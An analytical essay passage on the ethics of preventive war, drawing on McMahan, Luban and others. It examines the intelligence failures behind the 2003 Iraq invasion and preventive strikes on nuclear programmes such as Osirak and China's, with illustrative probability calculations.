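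McMahan's most controversial claim is that an intention alone can be enough to justify preventive killing. Suppose the patient's enemy has resolved to kill him but has made no plans. The enemy has still greatly increased the patient's risk of being murdered, and McMahan thinks he is responsible for that. McMahan admits that this view goes beyond both the law and mainstream just war theory. Acting on it would also be dangerous, since nobody has what he calls an "intentionometer" to detect other people's intentions.

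Up to this point McMahan is more permissive than Walzer. But a state's intentions are harder to judge than an individual's, because its leaders disagree among themselves and answer to competing pressures. And even when a government is planning an unjust attack, most of the people killed in a preventive war are soldiers who had no part in the planning and may know nothing about it.

McMahan considers whether soldiers become liable by joining an army that might one day give them an unjust order. He denies that being disposed to obey is enough, since that would make nearly every soldier in history a legitimate target. He finds it more plausible that volunteers share responsibility once their government starts planning an attack. Conscripts who don't know about the plan would share very little, and soldiers who will have left the army before the attack would share none. Because a preventive war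 would kill soldiers from all three groups, McMahan concludes that such a war could be just in principle but that a state could hardly ever justify one in practice.

McMahan assumed that a country's leaders were not normally feasible or suitable targets. The strikes that killed Ali Khamenei in February 2026 suggest that leaders have become easier to reach. An attack that killed only the people planning an unjust war would avoid much of his objection. But the attackers would still need to know what those people had planned, and the attack might start a war in which many others died.

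### A permission that every state could use

McMahan also reports an objection that critics made to the Bush administration's case. The administration accused Iraq of having weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and a habit of threatening America. The critics replied that all three charges also applied to the United States, with Iraq as the country threatened, yet nobody in Washington thought that this gave Iraq a right to attack.

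An American official could answer that only unjust threats count. But most people think their own country's threats are just, so every government would apply the rule in its own favour.

In *Preventive War*, the legal philosopher David Luban (2004) judges a rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. A general permission for preventive war would cover India and Pakistan, North Korea and Japan, Ethiopia and Eritrea, and any other pair of rivals in which one side saw a military opening. Luban agrees with Walzer's warning that this would lead to "innumerable and fruitless wars".

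Much of the trouble with permitting preventive war would remain even if every government were honest. Reasonable officials disagree about distant threats, and fear makes officials judge them badly. A rival's leaders may not know what they will do in five years. Once the war has started, nobody can find out whether the rival would have attacked. Luban adds that the permission would increase what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, since each rival would know that the other could lawfully strike at any time.

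Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, argues that a general ban on striking first limits this fear, because each state can risk waiting while the others are probably waiting too. Shue makes an exception for terrorists who are determined to kill whatever anyone else does, since threatening them can't make them more hostile. The exception covers only those terrorists, because a state that attacks people it has mistaken for them gives those people a reason to fight back.

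The best counterexample to the view that preventive war is always wrong is the case of Hitler. If Britain and France had attacked Germany in the mid-1930s, they might have prevented a far worse war. Luban accepts this and allows preventive war against rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to threaten others. He argues that an attack by such a state can be imminent in the sense of being very likely, even if it isn't close in time.

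Luban adds that only the likely victim may strike first. Saddam Hussein's Iraq met his description of a rogue state, but Luban thought it would have used any new weapons against Iran or perhaps Israel. Either of those countries might have had a case for attacking Iraq if it had been building a bomb, but the United States had no such case.

Luban also sees how a government could abuse his idea of imminence. Suppose an attack counts as imminent once its probability reaches 80 percent. If a rival has a 10 percent chance of attacking each year, independently of other years, the cumulative probability of an attack would reach 80 percent in a little over fifteen years. But a 10 percent annual chance suggests that the rival does not currently mean to attack. Luban therefore wants evidence of the rival's policy and intentions as well as a probability. He writes that it would not have been enough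 to say that Saddam Hussein's successors might one day give weapons to terrorists.

Luban excludes economic threats for the same reason. Japan depended on imported raw materials in 1941, and the American navy could have cut off the supply. If a threat to prosperity could justify preventive war, he argues, it would have justified the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Lee prefers to ban preventive war completely because governments can recognise a breach of a simple rule against striking first. Under Luban's exception for rogue states, they would argue endlessly about which states were rogue, a label the Bush administration had already used. The exception is probably right for a case like Germany in 1936, but it is much less safe when the state that wants to strike decides which cases are like that one.

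### Permission beforehand and judgment afterwards

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane try to take the decision to wage preventive war away from the attacker. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they argue that such a war can be justified only within a system of rules that holds governments to account. Before striking, a state would have to sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council, and agree to a later review by an impartial body.

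After the war, that body would check whether the state's claims had been accurate and its use of force proportionate. If not, the state would face penalties, which could include paying compensation and losing most of its say in how to run the occupied country. Governments that had opposed the action could also face penalties if the review found against them. If the Council blocked a proposal, the state could take it to a coalition of democracies with similar rules. Brookings' *Preventive war a useful tool* makes a related case for such a coalition, arguing that failing to persuade fellow democracies should make a government hesitate, as it should have over Iraq.

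Buchanan and Keohane expected powerful states to try to avoid paying. They suggest that a state could deposit assets in advance, as in the 1981 settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. The Security Council could also agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that a permanent member could not veto its own punishment.

The scheme assumes that a review can discover who was right. A review could have settled whether Iraq had the alleged weapons, because inspectors could look for them. A claim about what an enemy would have done is harder to check, because the war removes the chance to find out. The scheme also assumes that an endangered state can safely reveal its evidence and wait for a decision.

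In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, McMahan objects that another plan for new laws and institutions largely overlooks a moral constraint on preventive war. Buchanan and Keohane's scheme is open to a similar objection, because a fair hearing can make a mistaken war less likely but does not make an ignorant conscript liable to be killed.

No state has adopted the proposal. The countries most able to fight preventive wars would give up the most under it, while weaker countries might fear that the procedure would make attacks on them look respectable. Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, writes that he knows of no case in which international law stopped a government from going to war. The present system also does little to penalize a powerful attacker. The American letter to the Council justifying the 2026 attack on Iran is dated ten days after the attack began. Just Security's *Aggression,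 Plain and Simple* calls the attack a clear violation of the Charter, but it was replying to two scholars who had noted that some Western governments responded mildly or even supportively. A government that can expect that response has little reason to put its assets in escrow before attacking.

### The same deaths in two different wars

Suppose a country has rockets carrying a germ weapon that would kill 100,000 people in a neighbouring republic, and there is a 90 percent chance that it will use them within two years. Diplomacy has failed, and the republic will have no defence once the rockets are in the air. The republic can destroy the rockets now, but only by bombing the surrounding camps and killing 10,000 soldiers. Waiting would lead to an expected 90,000 deaths, nine times as many as striking.

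Suppose first that the country's rulers have ordered the attack, and the soldiers are volunteers who have trained for it and know its purpose. This case meets Walzer's conditions. The soldiers are liable on McMahan's account, and if the country has the record of a rogue state, Luban would let the republic strike. Buchanan and Keohane would still want the republic to present its evidence first.

Now suppose that the present government has no plan to attack, but analysts correctly estimate a 90 percent chance that a militarist party will take power next year and use the rockets. The soldiers are conscripts who will have gone home by then. Someone who counted only the deaths on each side would still strike. Walzer would refuse because nobody yet intends any harm, and Luban would probably refuse too, since the threat comes from the rulers' possible successors.

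On McMahan's view, the conscripts are like the five-year-old, so killing them would wrong them. He allows that preventing a disaster can outweigh even that wrong, and 90,000 expected deaths might be enough. He and the person counting deaths could then agree to bomb the camps, but McMahan would think the republic had done the conscripts a terrible injustice. If he treated them as he treats the child, he would also think it owed their families compensation.

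If the strike would kill 60,000 conscripts, the two would probably disagree about the act as well. It would still save an expected 30,000 lives, which is enough for someone who counts only deaths. McMahan doesn't say exactly how large the benefit must be, but he would surely want a much larger one before a government deliberately killed 60,000 innocent people. One could reply that the people in the republic are innocent too, and that more of them will die without the strike. Whether that reply succeeds depends on whether killing someone is worse than failing to save him, a question that better intelligence can't settle.

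Counting deaths doesn't always favour war, though. In the earlier example of the volunteers and the strike that kills 10,000, if the rulers are wavering and the chance of an attack is only 40 percent, striking still saves an expected 30,000 lives across the two sides. But if the precedent raised by five percentage points the chance of some other war that would kill 600,000 people, it would add 30,000 expected deaths and cancel the benefit. Luban's case against a general permission rests on harms like this one, which a frightened government is unlikely to count.

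At a one percent chance, waiting would lead to an expected 1,000 deaths. A government that followed the one percent rule would still bomb the camps and kill 10,000 soldiers.

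## Iraq in 2003: what was believed, what was found and what it cost

The leaders who ordered the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 were almost sure that Iraq had forbidden weapons, even though the invasion is the usual example of the one percent doctrine. The American political scientist Robert Jervis notes in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that foreign intelligence services, even in countries that opposed the war, apparently also believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

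The formal legal ground for war was Iraq's breach of the 1991 ceasefire terms. The rest of the case rested on three claims, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and that it might give such weapons to terrorists. The first seemed very likely at the time, American agencies disagreed about the second, and analysts in Washington and London thought the third unlikely.

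### How likely each claim seemed

The US intelligence agencies gave their joint view of Iraq's weapons in the National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (October 2002). They had high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They had moderate confidence that Iraq, which did not yet have a nuclear weapon, was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence in their ability to judge whether Saddam Hussein, in desperation, would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda.

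"Low confidence" meant that the agencies knew little about the question, not that they thought it improbable. The CIA (2002) came closer to giving a probability that month, when it released part of a closed hearing in a letter to the Senate Intelligence Committee. In the hearing, a senior intelligence official had called the likelihood of an unprovoked Iraqi attack with weapons of mass destruction "low" for the foreseeable future. The official thought Iraq's likelihood of using chemical or biological weapons was "pretty high" if the United States attacked first.

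Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, also judged in November 2001 that Iraq and al-Qaeda distrusted each other too much to cooperate in practice. It had seen no credible evidence that Iraq had secretly passed weapons technology to terrorists. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), led by John Chilcot, concluded that the committee's assessments gave no basis for thinking Iraq itself posed such a threat.

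Some invented numbers illustrate how one percent reasoning applied to Iraq. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that Iraq had the weapons, a 5 percent chance that it would then give some to terrorists, and a 25 percent chance that the terrorists would kill thousands of people with them. The chance of all three is about 1.1 percent. Certainty about the weapons would have raised it only to 1.25 percent, because most of the doubt was about what Saddam Hussein would do with them.

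Invading could also increase this danger. The agencies warned in the estimate that Saddam Hussein, if desperate enough, might see helping Islamist terrorists to attack America as his "last chance to exact vengeance". If the prospect of defeat had raised the chance of a handover from 5 percent to 50 percent, the chance of a mass killing would have risen to about 11 percent.

The director of the CIA, George Tenet, saw no conflict between the letter and the president's case for war. In *Statement by DCI George Tenet*, Tenet (2002) said the chances of an Iraqi attack were low "at this moment" but would grow with Iraq's arsenal. This preventive argument is reasonable, since a danger that is small this year can be large over ten years, but it depends on Iraq having a growing arsenal.

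On 18 March 2003 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons that the association between terrorist groups and tyrannies with such weapons was loose but hardening, and that the possibility of their coming together was "a real and present danger". Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, writes that neither government expected Iraq to arm terrorists soon, but both worried that it might eventually do so. The September 11 attacks had made leaders less willing to accept risk and more aware of improbable disasters.

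The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, accused officials of insisting without evidence that Saddam Hussein would give his weapons to terrorists. It also criticised them for treating nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a single threat. Grouping them together made it easy to combine the high probability of chemical weapons with the destructive power of nuclear ones. According to the Iraq Inquiry, any chemical or biological stocks Iraq had would largely have been for short-range battlefield use. Evidence of mustard gas shells was of little use in judging the chance of the mushroom cloud that Rice and Bush had warned of.

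There was also some evidence that deterrence worked on Iraq. It had plenty of chemical weapons during the 1991 war but did not use them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Iraq's former foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said that warnings of retaliation were the reason.

### Aluminium tubes and an informant in Germany

The agencies' high confidence about Iraq's weapons rested on little evidence. In the estimate, they wrote that Iraq had probably stocked between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the previous year, but admitted in the same sentence that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile.

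*Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the CIA's unclassified version of the estimate, left out some of the doubt in the secret text. In the secret version, the agencies wrote, "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's weapons efforts. The public version stated that "Baghdad hides large portions" of them. Both versions included the forecast that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade, but only the secret one referred readers at that point to a dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau.

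The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons. But it did not think the evidence made a compelling case that he had restarted a full programme, and it refused to predict when a programme it had not detected would produce a bomb. Most agencies also thought Iraq was developing drones that were probably meant to spread biological agents, but Air Force intelligence dissented, judging that they were mainly for reconnaissance.

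The nuclear dispute was largely about aluminium tubes. Iraq had been trying to buy large numbers of high-strength tubes, and most US intelligence agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were much more likely meant for artillery rockets, given how many Iraq wanted, how it had tested them and how little it had done to keep the purchases secret.

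The dissenters were right about the tubes, which had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. President Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, to investigate the failure. It found that analysts had concentrated on whether the tubes could work in centrifuges and neglected the evidence that they suited rockets better. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story". The commission's *Case Study* describes the result as "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

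Jervis notes that most agencies counted Iraq's use of intermediaries to buy aluminum tubes as evidence of a nuclear purpose. But UN resolutions also banned Iraq from importing the tubes for ordinary rockets, so it would have needed intermediaries in either case. Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations gives no reason to favor either one.

Chance and office routine also contributed to the mistake. A CIA analyst who had worked in the enrichment industry quickly decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. His superiors put this conclusion in the president's daily briefing before other agencies had examined the evidence, and the CIA then found it hard to change its position. Army rocket experts wrongly said that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which left the sceptics without a convincing alternative explanation. Tenet apparently did not learn of the dispute until the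 agencies were writing the estimate.

The Energy Department rejected the claim that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges. It still agreed with the majority of intelligence agencies that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and nobody asked what other evidence had persuaded it.

The evidence for biological weapons was even weaker. Almost everything the agencies believed about Iraq's supposed mobile germ factories came from one informant in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence would not give American agencies direct access to him. The only American who met him came away doubtful, and American analysts worked from summaries of German summaries. When aerial photographs seemed to contradict a crucial part of his story, the analysts dismissed them as Iraqi deception.

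Analysts trusted Curveball partly because his story matched what they already believed. They then treated the story as further support for those beliefs, and it seems to have led the chemical weapons analysts to raise their estimates. The match may have been weak evidence, since he could have found much of his material on the internet.

By early 2003 some CIA officers seriously doubted Curveball, but nobody told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was trying to remove weak claims from a speech to the Security Council. When one officer questioned the use of his material in the speech, the officer's superior replied that the war would happen "regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say".

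### Nearly a thousand inspections

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, four years after the previous team had left, and stayed until 18 March 2003, the day before the war began. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* lists 731 inspections at 411 sites by UNMOVIC, the commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and 237 at 148 sites by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which looked for nuclear work. Between them they visited 115 sites that nobody had inspected before.

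The nuclear inspectors found no evidence of a weapons programme. UNMOVIC found 14 empty rocket warheads that could have carried chemicals and no more than a litre of an ingredient for mustard gas. It found no mobile germ factories. Its most important discovery was that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles could fly farther than the UN allowed. Iraq let the inspectors supervise the destruction of about 70 of them.

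This did not prove that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq still could not account for large quantities of material from before 1991, including anthrax that it said it had destroyed. Inspectors requested 54 private interviews with scientists but got only 14. According to the British government's Butler review, which Jervis discusses, they had time to follow up only about half the leads Britain had given them.

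Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, acknowledged these gaps but warned in the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) that nobody should assume an item exists merely because Iraq cannot account for it. A laboratory might have destroyed a batch of anthrax without keeping records, in which case inspectors would find neither the anthrax nor any record of its destruction.

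In early March, Blix told the Security Council that his teams could carry out surprise inspections all over Iraq with relatively few difficulties. Most of the Council's members wanted the inspections to continue, but the United States did not, and Chilcot's inquiry concluded that the invasion was therefore not a last resort.

After the invasion, an American-led team of experts called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country with full access. Its final report appeared in 2004 under its second leader, Charles Duelfer. The team found no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear weapons programme after 1991, no stocks of germ weapons and no substantial stocks of chemical ones. It concluded that Iraq's effort to make 81-millimetre rockets best explained the aluminium tubes. The Robb-Silberman commission compared these findings with the main prewar assessments and called the assessments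 "all wrong", and the agencies had been right about little except the range of Iraq's missiles.

Duelfer also thought that Saddam Hussein probably meant to restart his weapons programmes if the UN lifted its sanctions, although the team found "no formal written strategy or plan" for doing so, according to RFE/RL. Supporters of the war can fairly cite this apparent intention, but it makes the invasion a preventive war against a programme that did not exist yet, which is a much weaker case than the one they made in public.

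### How much an empty search should have counted

Suppose, for illustration, that an official is 90 percent sure Iraq has stockpiles of weapons, and that each round of inspections has a 70 percent chance of finding them if they exist. Out of a thousand countries in the same position, 900 would have stockpiles and 100 would not. The first round would find stockpiles in 630 of the 900 and miss them in the other 270. If the round finds nothing in Iraq, Iraq could be one of those 270 or one of the 100 without stockpiles, so the chance that it has them is 270 out of 370, or 73 percent.

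A second empty round cuts the 270 to 81, and the chance to 45 percent. A third cuts the chance to 20 percent, below the 25 percent at which the war in the earlier example broke even. A government that followed the one percent rule would have to wait for a sixth empty round, because the chance is still about 2 percent after five and falls below one percent only after the sixth.

That assumes the rounds are independent, but if Iraq had found a way to fool inspectors once, it could probably do so again. The table also includes an official who thinks inspectors have only a 5 percent chance of success in each round, and another who thinks there is a one in five chance that any stockpiles are hidden too well for any inspection to find.

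| Empty rounds | 70 percent chance of detection | 5 percent chance of detection | 70 percent, unless Iraq's hiding is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 73% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 45% | 89% | 71% |
| 3 | 20% | 89% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 87% | 64% |

Even after a century of inspections that found nothing, the official in the last column would not put the chance that Iraq had weapons much below 64 percent. Most of the argument about Iraq's weapons was therefore about how well Iraq could hide them.

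This is close to Jervis's diagnosis of the failure. The agencies treated Iraqi deception as a fact when it was only a hypothesis, and they never asked what they would expect to see if Iraq had nothing to hide. The belief became "essentially impossible to disconfirm". In one memo, the CIA took years of fruitless searches for germ factories as a sign that they were "well hidden". When Iraq let the inspectors back in, analysts thought it did so partly because it was confident of fooling them. Duelfer later called the same decision a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004).

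The agencies had reason to be suspicious. After the 1991 war they discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme far more advanced than any of them had suspected, and they were determined not to be fooled again. But if Iraq was still hiding large programmes, there should have been other signs. The agencies could have asked why Iraq was not trying to buy other centrifuge parts, or why nobody had seen the safety equipment that mobile germ factories would need. They questioned Iraqi scientists around the world, but the estimate did not mention the lack of results. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, had told interviewers after defecting in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological weapons, but analysts gave this little weight.

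Policymakers had their own reasons to assume the worst. The Financial Times' *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) suggests that analysts and politicians reinforced each other's caution, with analysts stressing the downside of any risk and politicians then stressing the particular risk that Iraq was armed. An analyst who describes a 60 percent chance as "probably" and a minister who hears "almost certainly" have each made only a small adjustment. The Butler review found that British readers drew distinctions between words such as "likely" and "probable" that the people writing the assessments had not intended.

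Jervis doubts that better methods would have produced the right answer in 2002. Iraq had built and used such weapons before, had the money and scientists to do it again, and had no other obvious reason to obstruct inspectors. A careful analyst would have said that Iraq probably had active programmes and some chemical weapons, while admitting how much of this was inference. Jervis compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit against Saddam Hussein but not to convict him in a criminal court. Cheney had dismissed the civil standard in 2001, but the government could have met it on the question of Iraq's weapons.

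The Robb-Silberman commission is harsher. It accepts that the agencies started with a reasonable hypothesis, but says they came to presume it was true, so that analysts in effect required evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. It thinks the agencies could and should have come much closer to the truth.

Jervis is more persuasive about October 2002 than about March 2003. By March, the inspectors had been at work for over three months, had visited a site where Curveball's factories were supposed to be, and had seen the aluminium tubes in use as rocket parts. Nobody in Washington or London formally reassessed the intelligence, which the Butler review found "odd". Jervis suspects that analysts stopped examining the evidence carefully because they had realised the war would go ahead whatever they wrote.

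### Why an innocent regime looked guilty

Saddam Hussein could probably have helped himself by being more open. Duelfer's team found that he had been deliberately ambiguous about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, mainly to deter Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s. Some senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether Iraq had any.

Saddam Hussein wanted the UN to believe he had disarmed so that it would lift sanctions, but he wanted Iran and his enemies at home to suspect that he had not. No policy could achieve both aims, and he never chose between them. He also worried that unrestricted inspections would reveal his location to the Americans, who might kill him. By late 2002, according to the postwar studies that Jervis cites, he had convinced himself that the United States would not invade because it already had the military presence it wanted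 in the region.

Some of Iraq's suspicious behaviour had causes that would have sounded absurd if anyone had suggested them before the war. Iraqi scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and were afraid he would find out. The aluminium tubes had oddly precise specifications partly because engineers were compensating for other faults in the rocket, which they could not fix without quarrelling with one of Saddam's friends.

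Washington and London gave Saddam Hussein little reason to reveal the truth about his weapons programs. Jervis points out that they threatened him without any serious assurance that he would survive if he disarmed. Bush had already decided on regime change at the end of 2001. If Saddam expected to be overthrown anyway, he had less reason to give up a useful bluff.

Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors was weaker evidence of weapons than it seemed. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Iraq has weapons, and that an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time. If an unarmed Iraq would obstruct them only 10 percent of the time, obstruction raises the chance that Iraq has weapons to 90 percent. But an unarmed Iraq might also obstruct them often, because its regime was frightened, corrupt and keen to look dangerous. If it would do so 80 percent of the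 time, obstruction raises the chance of weapons only to 53 percent. Western officials assumed something like the first case when they were facing the second. The invasion was therefore the kind of mistaken attack that Debs and Monteiro's model predicts when a state cannot tell whether its rival is arming.

### What the war cost

By the time British combat forces left in 2009, the war had killed 179 British troops, almost 4,500 Americans and more than 100,000 Iraqis, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). The violence went on for years, and Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2023 that the war had directly killed 280,000 to 315,000 people in Iraq since the invasion. Roughly 185,000 to 210,000 of them were civilians, and the rest included soldiers, police, opposition fighters and contractors. Nobody has an exact count, and these figures leave out people who died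 because the war had ruined hospitals and water supplies.

The same project put the cost to the US government at about $1.8 trillion by 2023, or $2.9 trillion including veterans' care until 2050. Both sums include later operations in Syria against Islamic State, a group that grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. That branch became powerful in the disorder after the invasion.

Iran gained most from the removal of its old enemy. The US Army's history of the war, published in 2019, concluded that Iran appeared to be the only victor. In 2026 the State Department cited attacks by Iranian-backed militias to justify attacking Iran, and many of those militias had formed in Iraq after 2003.

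The invasion is not to blame for every death in Iraq since 2003. Saddam Hussein's regime killed many people and would probably have killed more. A rebellion like the one that began in Syria in 2011 might have led to civil war in Iraq even without the invasion. But the war did far more harm than its planners expected, which affects the argument about probability.

Suppose a nuclear attack would have killed 500,000 people and the war was certain to prevent it. If the war killed 300,000 people, it would have reduced expected deaths only if the probability of the attack was above 60 percent. An official who expected a quick victory with 10,000 deaths would have put that threshold at 2 percent. A government that was minimising expected loss could therefore have come close to the one percent threshold if it was optimistic about the war.

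Officials were optimistic even though US intelligence agencies had warned that the aftermath would be difficult and that an invasion might increase support for terrorists. This time the agencies were right, but their warnings had little effect. Chilcot called British planning for the aftermath "wholly inadequate".

### Whether the weapons were the real reason

Some of the war's critics think weapons were a public justification for a war the administration wanted anyway. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says officials paid close attention to Iraq well before the September 11 attacks. Neoconservatives favoured using American power to remove hostile regimes, and the Archive regards their long campaign as a primary influence on Bush's policy. In testimony quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Powell said the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, had seen the attacks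 as "one way" to deal with Iraq.

The order of events supports this view. Bush settled on regime change months before the October 2002 estimate, which the agencies wrote in a hurry and only because Congress insisted on it. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* notes that neither Bush nor Rice read the whole estimate at the time, and that the publicity campaign for the war began before it was written. Pfiffner's *Intelligence and Decision Making before the War with Iraq* says that Bush never held a formal meeting of the cabinet or the National Security Council on whether to go to war. In London, the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, complained that a draft paper about countries with dangerous weapons did not yet show "why there is an exceptional threat from Iraq".

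In a May 2003 interview, Wolfowitz named weapons of mass destruction, support for terrorism and the regime's treatment of the Iraqi people as reasons for the war. The passage is quoted in the notes to *War and Decision*, a memoir by the former Pentagon official Douglas Feith. Wolfowitz also said officials had emphasised weapons because it was the one reason everybody in the government could agree on.

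But officials were not simply lying about the weapons. Commanders took elaborate measures to protect their troops from chemical attack, and the intelligence agencies reacted with disbelief when the search after the invasion found nothing. The official investigations found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions. Jervis largely agrees, though he thinks the approach of war discouraged anyone from reconsidering whether Iraq had the weapons. The same agencies resisted heavy pressure to say that Saddam Hussein was working with al-Qaeda.

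Fear after September 11 and an existing wish to remove Saddam Hussein probably both contributed to the war. The fear helps explain its timing but not the choice of Iraq, since British analysts thought Iran, North Korea and Libya were all more serious nuclear and missile proliferation risks. Some officials already wanted to remove him, and the new fear made it much easier for them to win over people who did not. Powell, many Democrats and many Labour members of parliament would probably have opposed the war if they had known how little weapons capability Iraq had.

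The Iraq war shows how easily people who have already made up their minds can use the one percent rule's low standard of proof. If even a small chance that Saddam Hussein might arm terrorists is enough to justify war, no intelligence report is likely to prevent it. The war is weaker evidence of what happens when a government sincerely follows the rule, because leaders were almost certain the weapons existed and some of them had other reasons to invade. A single false alarm is also too little evidence to judge how often such a rule would be wrong.

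Bush later said that he would have invaded even if he had known the truth about Iraq's weapons programmes, because Saddam Hussein wanted such weapons and sanctions could only have slowed him down. Jervis thinks this is essentially correct for the period after Bush began moving towards war in the winter of 2001–2. The inspectors could not have refuted that argument, because it concerned what Saddam Hussein might do after they left.

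## Attacks on nuclear programmes: Osirak, Syria and Iran

An air raid on one building kills far fewer people than an invasion, so justifying it should take much less evidence. In the earlier example of a threat to a million people, a raid that removed as much of the danger as the war but killed only 1,000 people would break even at a probability of 0.125 percent. A one percent chance would then be more than enough to justify the raid, which makes attacks on nuclear sites the most favourable test of the one percent doctrine.

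The calculation assumes that the target won't change its behaviour after an attack, but a government that loses a reactor may give up, start again in secret or fight back.

### Osirak and the programme that followed it

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was close to starting up. Israel's leaders had disagreed about how dangerous it was. Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that an Iraqi bomb would bring a second Holocaust, but the heads of Mossad and military intelligence opposed the raid. Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), international inspectors visited the site, and French technicians were due to work there for years. Begin announced afterwards that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy now known as the Begin doctrine.

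Many people concluded that the Osirak raid had worked, and Iraq never did get a bomb. According to a passage quoted by Duck of Minerva, the raid halted Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out".

Using Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack instead triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on it. Another reactor would have been easy to see and bomb, so the Iraqis turned to enriching uranium, which was harder and slower but possible to hide. The programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to building a nuclear weapon. The 1991 war over Kuwait and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Its discovery that year badly embarrassed Western intelligence agencies and made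 them unwilling to believe Iraq in 2002.

The bombing also left Iraq with about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that France had supplied as fuel for the reactor. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to make a bomb from its reactor fuel.

In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter doubts that the reactor was much of a threat. It was poorly equipped to make plutonium, and the French and the inspectors would probably have noticed if Iraq had tried. If he is right, Israel's attack helped to create a larger danger than the one it removed.

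By contrast, *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli research centre, argues that the attacks on Iraq and Syria set both programmes back for much longer than technical delays would have. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower route. But that was a gain only if Iraq would otherwise have taken the faster one, and she found no weapons programme in 1981 to slow down.

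A raid can make a state more likely to attempt a nuclear weapon but less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a state will try to build a bomb, and that it would be certain to succeed within ten years if it tried. A raid that cuts its chance of success to 50 percent but raises the chance that it tries to 60 percent would increase the chance of a bomb from 20 percent to 30. If the state was instead 80 percent likely to try before the raid and certain to try afterward, the chance of a bomb would fall from 80 percent to 50.

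A raid is therefore most useful against a government that has already decided to build a bomb. Someone who follows the one percent rule cannot distinguish that government from one that has not decided, because he treats both as certain to be trying. Every raid then appears to cut the danger from 100 percent to 50, and he leaves out the risk of provoking a new programme.

### China in 1964 and Syria in 2007

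Nobody in Washington doubted that China was building a bomb. President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China under Mao Zedong would be close to intolerable. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who reconstructed the episode from declassified files in 2000, describe plans that ranged from air strikes to sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

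The most influential argument against a strike came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. He expected China to remain cautious, because a few bombs would not protect it from a far larger American arsenal. He also argued that a raid might miss facilities the Americans had not found, and that China could rebuild the rest within a few years. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack to prevent it. China tested one the following month.

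China has not used a nuclear weapon in the six decades since its first test in 1964, and it kept a fairly small arsenal for most of that time. An American president visited Beijing in 1972. But China later helped Pakistan build its bomb, so a supporter of striking in 1964 could argue that the decision not to strike led to the campfire meeting in Kandahar. The good outcome also doesn't prove that the risk was small, because a gamble with a one in five chance of disaster usually ends well.

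The one percent rule would not have helped with this decision, since the probability of a Chinese bomb was already close to 100 percent. Officials had to judge what China would do with it and whether a strike would do more harm.

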